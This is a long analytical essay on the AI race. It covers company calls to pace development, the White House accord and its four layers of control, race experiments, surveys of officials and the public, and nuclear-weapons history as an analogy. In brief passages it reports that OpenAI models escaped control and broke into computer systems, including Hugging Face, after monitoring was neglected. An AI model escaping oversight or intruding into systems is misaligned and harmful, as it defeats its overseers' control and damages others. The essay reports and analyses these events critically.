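On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, came out in November and proposed legislation for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A laboratory with a much stronger new model would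 also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

On November 30, The Next Web reported, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring AI ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to collaborate but objected that developers could easily game this measure, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which the measure does not capture well.

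This behavior would fit two companies that want to slow down and disagree only about how to measure speed, but it would also fit two companies that each prefer the measure on which they do better. A company gives up nothing by publicly supporting a rule until the rule exists. The calls are therefore better evidence that the executives feel pressure than that they would accept a loss. The employees' letter is somewhat stronger evidence, because its signatories asked for limits on the work they are paid to do.

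David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Large companies can gain from regulation. A company with billions in quarterly revenue can easily afford a $50 million audit that could bankrupt a start-up, and a rule that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposal from June 2026 that gives this reading some support. One leading developer proposed turning several state AI laws into federal law on condition that the states could no longer regulate the subject themselves, which would spare the company a growing number of state rules.

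Parts of Amodei's plan don't fit Sacks's reading well. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply to whichever company had just built a much stronger model, and its competitors could use that time to catch up. A company interested only in keeping its position would be unlikely to propose it. Self-interest and sincere fear can also lead to the same proposal, and showing that a company would profit from a rule does not show that the danger is imaginary.

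Other critics accuse Anthropic of not acting on its own warnings. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on November 18 calls it "not a safe AI company", because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cite the February decision on pausing as evidence. By November 24 they had counted over 1,000 signatories, ranging from safety researchers to supporters of faster AI development. Good intentions alone can't easily answer the charge, because if the danger is as large as Anthropic says, its own speed adds to it. Anthropic's defence is the collective action argument in its February policy.

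### The White House Accord

So far the companies have signed only a much weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the accord covers today's most advanced models rather than superintelligence in particular. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese company takes part.

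Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies agree to if they train and deploy such models. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, whether it behaves as intended, and risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again. Finally, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

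In the case of the OpenAI emails, two employees took their warning to executives who had a release date to meet. The warning might have had a better chance of being acted on if it had come from a separate team that checked the monitoring and could report directly to the board.

The accord lets each company decide its own speed. Gan notes that it also sets no penalties and does not require anyone to publish the audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law, and several bills in Congress would go further.

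### What the companies believe they are doing

Nothing in this record amounts to a knowing sacrifice. The documented harm from the escaped models consists of break-ins to computer systems.

Anthropic comes closest to accepting a gamble, because it acknowledges the risk in writing, weighs it against the benefits and continues. Amodei's published estimate of the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe is 10–25%, and the company warned investors in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is weaker evidence, because lawyers list every conceivable danger in such documents. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Anthropic's own policy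 also requires it to explain whether the benefits of its models to the world justify the risks of training and releasing them.

How bad that gamble is depends on what would happen if the company withdrew, just as it does for a government facing a rival. Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how one company's withdrawal would change the risk. Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. But it has published no figures that would let outsiders check this, and a company with large commercial reasons to continue is not the best judge.

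By contrast, the OpenAI executives who answered the two employees seem to have taken a risk without examining it. Altman and Brockman have since written about loss of control as a real danger. But the employees had warned that poor monitoring left OpenAI unable to tell how advanced its models were or to keep them secure. The executives pressed on without better monitoring, so they lacked the information they needed to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

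## What people choose in simulated races and what risk they say they accept

Outsiders rarely learn why a company or government chose speed over safety, or how much danger its leaders thought they were accepting. So researchers have put people in simulated races, where every player knows the odds, and have asked officials how much risk would be too much.

### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online to play companies in a technology race. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more per round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, two unsafe players earned 2 each, and when their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the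 safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won using unsafe moves could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe moves in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback. Players who tied faced the same risk, but players who lost the race faced none.

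The table gives the expected earnings, in units, of players who never change their approach, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

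When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, always being unsafe earns the most whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always being safe and always being unsafe is a trust dilemma, because a player does best by matching the rival. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, so some temptation to be unsafe remained even at 90%. Over nine rounds against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe move would win the race with only a 10% risk of a setback, raising the player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

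Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be safer with a 90% maximum risk than with a 60% one, and that a player's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. Players chose unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, although a winner who chose unsafe that often with a 90% maximum had about an even chance of losing everything. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first players behaved. That group chose unsafe 64% of the time, a modest difference given how much lower its maximum risk was. To measure appetite for risk, the researchers had asked each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, but the choice did not predict how they raced.

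The researchers also looked for patterns they had not predicted. The most robust was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move had been unsafe. This effect was smaller but still clear in more complex versions of the analysis. It fell just short of significance in the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance. In that model, the best predictor was the player's own last move, and people were less likely to choose unsafe right after doing so.

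The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest model that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose the unsafe move. In a fuller model, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but only after a round in which both players had chosen the safe move. That result was barely significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left the player's first move out of the model (p = 0.113). The game's rules may also explain part of the effect. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, recklessness could hurt only a player who won or tied, so someone far behind had little to lose.

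Some of this behaviour may be random. A person choosing at random would make the unsafe choice half the time, which is not far from 56%. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. It best fitted the experiment when earnings had little influence on which strategies spread. This makes the experiment a poor test of the race models, whose players weigh every risk against the prize.

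The players risked only their own money, which is what matters most for the question of human costs. A setback took nothing from the rival or anyone else, so the experiment shows people being reckless with their own money, not sacrificing others. They might have been more or less careful with a stranger's earnings. Researchers could test this by having a setback wipe out the earnings of someone outside the race. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition.

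### Forty-three rehearsals

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising also includes the spies, treaties and armies of an international race. Some players form the governments of the United States and China, and others run technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team picks up to two policies and decides, secretly if it chooses, what its AI researchers will work on. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

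Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option of delaying over safety concerns, and no team took it. Players running companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, then often cut corners on safety near the end. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator then secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large research resources tried to cheat.

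Players were more careful earlier on and became less cautious mainly at the last step. This fits the models of Tan and RAND, in which restraint is hardest near the end of the race. In almost every game at least one team pushed for safety, and in some the teams paused before reaching the most advanced level, which often prevented a catastrophe. Teams playing China took safety at least as seriously as teams playing the United States, and both usually behaved more responsibly than the companies.

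A team that deployed its AI after the facilitator had raised the danger was, within the game, risking everyone's lives, but its players knew they were in no real danger. Teams also had little reason to wait, because the game had a last turn and there might be no later turn in which waiting paid off. The designers had also built some of the racing into the rules, under which the companies push ahead unless the governments act early, creating problems that the governments then have to deal with.

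The players were not typical either. Most of the groups came from universities, training courses, think tanks and AI companies, largely in Britain and the United States. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people work on risks from AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone with expert knowledge of the field. None of the players delayed a dangerous system, though one would expect such people to be among the first to do so. This may show that a race puts strong pressure even on people who fear it. But their task was to act as presidents and chief executives would, so it may show only how reckless they think such leaders are.

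It is also unclear whether the players were good judges of how leaders would behave. Players from Europe and North America had to guess what Chinese leaders would do. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Real officials, such as those in Jake Sullivan's still-classified White House exercise, would make better stand-ins for leaders.

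The results also depend heavily on the judgement of three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they describe most patterns with words such as "often" instead of counts. Their finding about the final delay is more reliable than the rest because it depends only on whether any team ever chose that delay.

In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the other from deploying its AI, because it feared what the winner would do with it. After running the games, the facilitators came to think that an agreement letting democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy was critical. Although committed to Western values, they also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms. In the race models' terms, such an agreement would lower enmity, which makes caution more attractive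 to both sides. But each side would have to trust the winner to honour the agreement once nobody could enforce it.

### The risk that officials would accept

Asking officials for their own views avoids the guesswork of role-play, but their answers don't commit them to anything. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the American government or still did, typically for about ten years. They included former under secretaries and retired generals.

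*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that ran the survey, defines an AI-caused catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people. Forty per cent of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. Most put the risk of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

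They considered losing control of AI much more likely. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Many of them evidently think that people could lose control of AI without millions dying. A leader who shared that view could accept a high risk of losing control without believing that this risked mass death.

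The survey then asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, which could be as strict as Compton's three in a million. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

A 5% chance of killing 10 million people means 500,000 expected deaths, and a 20% chance means 2 million. Those are minimums, because the catastrophe could be larger. So a sizeable minority of people close to American policy say that leadership in AI would be worth this risk. Their answers are much more direct evidence than speeches about winning, because they were asked about both the risk and the benefit. Accepting this risk is still much less extreme than the "Better dead than Red" attitude, because a catastrophe that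 killed 10 million people would leave more than 99% of humanity alive.

The institute emphasized the comparison between the two answers most. Of the 56 people who gave a numerical answer to both, 34 (61%) put the probability of a catastrophe at or above the limit they thought acceptable. Those 34 were less than a third of everyone surveyed. The answers were ranges, and for nine of the 34 the estimate and the limit fell in the same range, so either could have been higher. Only 45% of the 56 clearly put the risk above their own limit, although one heading in the report attributes this view to "most experts".

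| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Above | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Below | 39% | 22 |

Even the people in the top row might not want the United States to stop. Their estimate covered catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, including a terrorist's or China's, while their limit concerned the risk they would accept to pursue leadership. Suppose an official thinks the total risk is 6%, would accept 5%, and believes that American restraint would lower the total only to 5.5%. Even with restraint, the risk would remain above the official's limit. Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about the same issue of how much danger one more racer adds. Resolving it for this survey would have required asking respondents how much of the risk depended on what the United States did.

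As a group, the survey's respondents showed little enthusiasm for a race to build superintelligence. Asked about speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety or strongly favoured it, and 29% preferred speed. Only 2% strongly prioritised speed, compared with 12% for safety. When asked what kind of AI they would develop first, only 10% chose highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, the category closest to superintelligence.

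American policy has favoured speed more than they do. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But the strategy is about how quickly the armed forces adopt AI, and the quoted sentence doesn't include an estimate of the lives at stake.

The survey was not meant to represent all American officials. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked people to suggest others, and paid $150 to those who finished. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who see AI as an important policy issue. An official who thinks the danger is science fiction has little reason to answer more than 70 questions about it. The survey is therefore a poor measure of how many officials hold that view,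 even though they are the most likely to take the risk without examining it.

The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and gave Han a grant for the race experiment. It is a non-profit that hosts a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The Institute for Security and Technology says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and Fernández Domingos and Han published a study in which both of their main predictions failed. Still, the funder has a clear interest in evidence that AI is dangerous and that racing makes people reckless, so similar studies with other funders would be useful.

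Opinions may also have changed since the survey. Tkeshelashvili points out in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) that the survey closed just before the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Respondents therefore estimated how likely AI was to escape human control without knowing about the most prominent example so far.

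### What the public wants

Polls suggest that most Americans consider US leadership in AI important but think AI is developing too fast. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people in which 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader. But in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. A month earlier, 73% of those in a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

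Opinion may have shifted in the year and a half between the RAND and AP-NORC polls, but the different questions alone could explain both results. RAND asked where the United States should stand relative to others, without mentioning any risk or cost. AP-NORC asked about the pace of the technology, but not about what would happen if the United States slowed down and China did not. The same person could want the United States to lead and also think the technology is moving too fast.

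Many Americans probably hold both views. If the two polls described the same population at the same time, at least 36% would both rate leadership at 6 or more and think AI is moving too fast (72 + 64 − 100). The views are consistent, because a person can want everyone to slow down but not want to do it alone.

RAND's conclusion that Americans see AI as a "must-win" competition goes further than its questions allow. People will readily call something important if the question doesn't mention what they would have to give up for it. RAND's own analysis also suggests that respondents had different things in mind. Those who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that support for American leadership has more to do with the opportunities of the technology, and worry about China with general feelings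 about the country. Neither attitude amounts to a belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage.

Pollsters could test the claim about human costs much more directly by asking whether the United States should slow down if China refused to, or what chance of 10 million deaths people would accept to stay ahead. They could also vary who would die, since people might answer differently about Americans, Chinese people or everyone. Of the surveys here, only the one of practitioners measured what respondents would accept in exchange for leadership, and it did not specify whose lives were at stake.

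All of these surveys were also American. The practitioners worked in the United States, and RAND, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac polled the American public. The surveys don't measure how much risk Chinese officials would accept, or whether people in China think AI is moving too fast. Players in Intelligence Rising often portrayed China as the more careful side, but that is mainly evidence of what Western players imagine. An American leader deciding whether to trust China to keep to a pause would need to know what Chinese leaders think of the danger.

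## What governments did to their own people to build nuclear weapons

The nuclear arms race is the closest historical case of governments harming their own people for a strategic lead. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Both exposed workers, soldiers and civilians to radiation while developing their weapons, as Britain, France and China did later. Hurry caused some of this harm. The rest came from ignorance, secrecy or indifference, and might well have happened in slower programmes too.

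### Mayak

The Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb at Mayak, a secret complex in the southern Urals that prisoners and soldiers built with picks and shovels. Forced labour also helped supply the uranium. According to *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Stalin handed uranium mining to Lavrenty Beria's secret police in December 1944, and two months later they turned to deported Crimean Tatars for workers.

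*Where Radiobiology Began in Russia*, by the physician Mira Kosenko (2010), shows that the people in charge knew radiation could kill. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, reported that animals exposed to a small experimental reactor, which first ran in December 1946, had all died. By the time Mayak's first reactor started in June 1948, published research suggested that a single exposure of about 100 roentgens could cause radiation sickness. The plant set its exposure limit at 15 roentgens a year.

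In January 1949 the reactor had to stop because its aluminium pipes had corroded so badly. It held all the uranium the project had accumulated. Beria, Kurchatov and two other officials decided to save the uranium by having workers pull out the fuel by hand, sort it and reload it. All the men at the site, including thousands of prisoners, took part, and they removed 39,000 pieces of fuel. Efim Slavsky, then the chief engineer, wrote that the leaders saved the uranium "at the greatest cost: the overexposure of personnel to radiation".

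This is the closest the early Soviet programme came to knowingly sacrificing people, though specialists later said they had not expected the fuel to be so radioactive after a few months' use. Kurchatov also inspected some of the fuel and, by Slavsky's account, could have died doing so.

Overexposure then became routine. A former worker recalled that soldiers mopped up radioactive spills for 10 to 20 minutes at a time, receiving about 5 roentgens per visit and up to 45 in three months, before a fresh team replaced them. Managers would have had no reason to replace the teams unless they knew the work was harmful.

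Nobody knows how many people died. The Environment & Society Portal counts 17,245 workers who received overdoses between 1948 and 1958. *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers* (Sokolnikov, Preston and colleagues, 2015) followed 25,757 workers up to 2008 and attributed about 97 of 1,825 cancer deaths to radiation from outside the body, with a margin of error that implies a range of roughly 25 to 170. The full toll was probably much higher, because that count leaves out leukaemia and cancers of the lung, liver and bone, where plutonium collects. The count also relies on the plant's personnel records, and Kosenko found no trace of what happened to the prisoners.

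Experts disagree about how much haste was to blame. *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, a statistical paper on the same workers, attributes their exposure to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. But ignorance cannot explain why managers at Mayak broke their own rules. Used fuel was supposed to cool for more than 20 days so that the most intense radiation could fade, and managers often cut this short to get plutonium sooner. According to Physics World, American plants did the same.

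Yet doses at Mayak were substantially higher than at Hanford, the American plutonium plant, so hurry was only part of the cause. The historian Kate Brown adds that Mayak's leaders saved money on training and safety, while security officials kept workers ignorant of the dangers. Doses also fell while the arms race continued. According to Sokolnikov and colleagues, workers hired in 1948–53 received an average of 690 milligrays over their careers, compared with 162 for those hired in 1959–63, when the Soviet arsenal was growing much faster. Mayak could evidently make plutonium far more safely once it had time to improve its methods, so damaging the early workers' health gained the Soviet Union a few years.

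### The Techa River and the 1957 explosion

Mayak also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river where most people in the villages downstream got their drinking water. The design allowed for 10 curies of radioactivity a day, but the actual average was about 4,300, and the worst days reached 100,000. Kosenko writes that the designers and operators knew people drank the water. When she asked them years later why they had gone ahead, they said they had hoped the river would dilute the waste. They first measured the radioactivity in July 1951, two and a half years after the dumping began.

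Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, date 98% of the release to the two years from December 1949. The Soviet Union had already tested its first bomb by then, so the worst dumping served the demand for more bombs. The government wanted a drastic increase in plutonium, the waste tanks filled up, and managers did not dare to interrupt production.

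Before the measurements, officials took a risk they had largely not examined, hoping the river would dilute the waste. Once the measurements showed the danger, they sent most of the waste to a lake instead, but told villagers to avoid the river because of bacteria. They moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and about 1960, after those people had received most of their radiation. Leaving them there for so long comes close to knowingly sacrificing them, but by then it did more to protect a secret and save money than to speed up the weapons program.

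Researchers attributed roughly 50 cancer deaths among riverside residents by the end of 1989 to radiation. These made up about 40% of the 50 leukaemia deaths and 3% of the 969 deaths from other cancers. A later study raised the leukaemia share to 63%. *Soviet Nuclear Bomb Drive Took a Vast Human Toll* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reports that the true number may never be known because clinics falsified their records to hide any sign of radiation. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that the United States stopped funding joint research on the victims after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, with many results still unpublished.

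In the Kyshtym accident of September 29, 1957, a waste tank at Mayak overheated and exploded. The fallout reached an area where 270,000 people lived. Several of the instruments for monitoring the tanks had failed years before. When a technician saw yellow smoke that afternoon, the crew looked for an electrical fault. The accident came from an unexamined risk, and years of neglecting waste contributed more to it than any particular deadline did.

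Mayak's managers evacuated the three worst-hit villages within two weeks, and about 10,200 people eventually left the area. In *The Kyshtym Explosion*, Brown describes children burying contaminated crops with their bare hands, and officials who abandoned plans to resettle more villages because rebuilding them cost too much. Kosenko's report mentions no immediate deaths, although other accounts claim about 200. At least 20,000 military builders helped clean up, and she found no information on what happened to 92% of them.

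### Troops, milk and islanders

On September 14, 1954, the Soviet army exploded a 40-kiloton bomb near Totskoye, in the Orenburg region, and soon afterwards marched about 45,000 soldiers through the area around the blast. The army wanted to practise breaking through fortified lines in a nuclear war, so the exercise did nothing to speed up the bomb programme. Soviet doctors had been diagnosing radiation sickness at Mayak since 1950, though secrecy may have kept their findings from the army. Exploding the bomb in the air reduced the fallout on the ground. There is no reliable count of the sick or dead, but the commanders probably accepted a risk to their soldiers' health.

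The American army held similar exercises in Nevada. A 1980 study of 3,224 men at one 1957 test found nine cases of leukaemia, when about 3.5 were expected. But a later study of about 115,000 American test veterans found no clear rise in leukaemia with radiation dose. The march at Totskoye therefore may not have killed many people.

American tests did more harm to people far from the test sites. Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 bombs above ground in Nevada. Radioactive iodine fell on pasture across the country, passed through cows into milk, and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank the milk. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that this would cause 10,000 to 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer. A later estimate was 49,000, with a range of 11,300 to 212,000. Most patients survive, but if one in twenty died, 49,000 cases would mean about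 2,450 deaths.

The government tested in Nevada partly because a site at home was quicker to use than one in the Pacific and the Korean War had just begun. But protecting the milk supply from fallout would not have delayed the bombs. Radioactive iodine loses half its strength every eight days, so only about 3% is left after 40 days. Dairies could have turned contaminated milk into powder or cheese and stored it until the iodine decayed, or farmers could have given their cows stored feed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, warned makers of photographic film about fallout so that they could protect their stock, but it did not warn dairies or parents. In the early years the commission paid little attention to the danger from milk, so the risk went unexamined. By the late 1950s scientists understood the danger, and continuing without precautions was closer to a knowing sacrifice.

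Congress apologised in 1990 and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests and developed certain cancers. By 2024 the programme, which also covered uranium miners and test workers, had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 40,000 claimants. It lapsed that year, and Congress revived and enlarged it in 2025.

In the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed on behalf of the United Nations, the worst radiation exposure came from a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo on March 1, 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. Forecasts had also shown some winds turning towards inhabited islands, but the commanders knowingly took that risk and went ahead without moving the people of Rongelap. Waiting for a better wind might have delayed the test by days, which could hardly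 have affected the arms race.

National Cancer Institute scientists estimated in 2010 that American tests would cause about 170 extra cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese. By then a tribunal had awarded victims more than $2 billion, but the United States had given it a fund of only $150 million. The Soviet test site in Kazakhstan also harmed people living nearby, and *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations* links higher doses there to more cancer deaths.

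In 1957 Britain was rushing to build a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could rule one out. The government used its two reactors at Windscale, built to make plutonium, to produce tritium as well. The historian Lorna Arnold describes how engineers changed the fuel cartridges to increase the reactors' output, which reduced the margin of safety. Operators also had too few thermometers in the right places to know how hot the core was, and on October 10 they discovered that it was on fire.

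After the Windscale fire, the British government had farmers pour away the milk from about 500 square kilometres, the kind of precaution that Americans downwind of the Nevada tests never got. Researchers estimate that the fire caused up to about 240 cancers, too few to detect among all the others. *Cancer mortality and morbidity among plutonium workers at the Sellafield plant*, a separate study, reports no sign that lung cancer deaths rose with dose in just over half of the plutonium workers it covered. British officials took a risk they had not examined because they were under time pressure, much as the race models would predict, but the harm was far less than at Mayak.

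### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium work. Their colleague Hans Bethe soon found faulty assumptions in Teller's calculation and concluded that such a reaction could not happen.

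Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. At each temperature, they compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. A fire could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Even when they assumed that nitrogen fused very easily, the loss was always larger. The margin was narrowest, about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures that no planned bomb could reach. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

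The report contains no probability of disaster. Compton's threshold of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. Buck wrote that a calculation had put the risk just below that limit, but nobody has found the calculation. Bethe insisted that the chance had always been zero. Compton's 1956 memoir describes his horror at the idea but gives no number. Compton may have misremembered the figure, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

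The first bomb test is still the clearest early case of people accepting a gamble with everyone's life, although the gamble was much smaller than the legend suggests. The scientists could not test their theory without exploding a bomb, and calculations that look sound can be wrong, as the one for Castle Bravo was. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error in their argument, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster given such an error, the total risk would have been 10 in a million, over three times Compton's supposed limit. When the bomb went off, the science administrator James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

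A small group of scientists and officials decided on behalf of the whole world to test the first atomic bomb, two months after the surrender of Germany, whose bomb project had been the original reason for hurrying. But they had carefully studied the risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it was negligible. In 1942, when many of them believed Germany was ahead, Arthur Compton was ready to give up the bomb rather than risk mankind. Their example gives little support to the idea that fear of a rival makes people accept a 10% chance of extinction.

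### Eating grass

In 1965 Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves, even go hungry" to get their own. Leaders of poor countries can harm their people without exposing anyone to radiation, by spending money on weapons when it might have bought food or medicine. Bhutto came to power and started the weapons programme in 1972. Pakistan remained poor, and American sanctions over the bomb reduced the aid it received, but its economy grew by about 6% a year in the 1980s and it had no famine. Bhutto was willing to threaten more hardship than Pakistanis actually suffered for the bomb.

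A famine in North Korea in the mid-1990s killed between about 240,000 and 3 million or more people, according to various estimates. The bomb programme is unlikely to have been the main cause. Cheap Soviet supplies had ended, floods ruined harvests, and the state food distribution system collapsed. North Korea had also agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and other help, so its main route to a bomb was closed during the worst years of the famine.

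Military spending in general is harder to excuse. Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland found that North Korea's government cut its own food purchases when foreign aid arrived, and that it bought about 40 fighter aircraft from Kazakhstan in 1999. Leaders who buy jets while their people are hungry knowingly put defence ahead of lives, even if the jets did not cause the famine.

China's leaders made a similar choice about the bomb itself in the summer of 1961. Near the end of a famine that killed tens of millions, they debated whether the country could still afford the nuclear programme, and they kept it. Cancelling it would not have ended the famine, which came mainly from forced collectivisation and the state seizing too much grain, but the leaders knew people were starving when they decided to keep funding the programme.

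### What changed when people learned of the harm

Fallout became a political problem once people learned that it was reaching their children. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body and settles in bones and teeth. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Later that year, researchers and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth. They eventually gathered about 300,000 and found that strontium-90 levels in the teeth rose as testing increased.

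The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958. They had rushed to complete tests before the pause, and the United States carried out 77 that year, more than in any previous year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. President Kennedy told Americans that fallout was "not a natural health hazard" and "not a statistical issue". He also wanted to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, so the campaign against fallout's health risks was only one of several reasons for the treaty.

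The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did far more to protect people from fallout than to hinder weapon designers. Tests moved underground, where the United States alone held about 700 more. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, because neither had signed and both were still catching up. Governments gave up the most harmful way of testing only when they had another good way to compete.

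### How far this applies to AI

Some of this history resembles the conduct of AI companies. Mayak's managers did not measure radioactivity in the Techa for two and a half years, and OpenAI's executives continued tests after employees warned that the company was not monitoring them properly. In both cases, people under pressure to deliver went without information that might have made them stop. The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, which left governments' relative positions unchanged. This suggests that governments will readily adopt AI safety measures that do the same, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would accept a pause.

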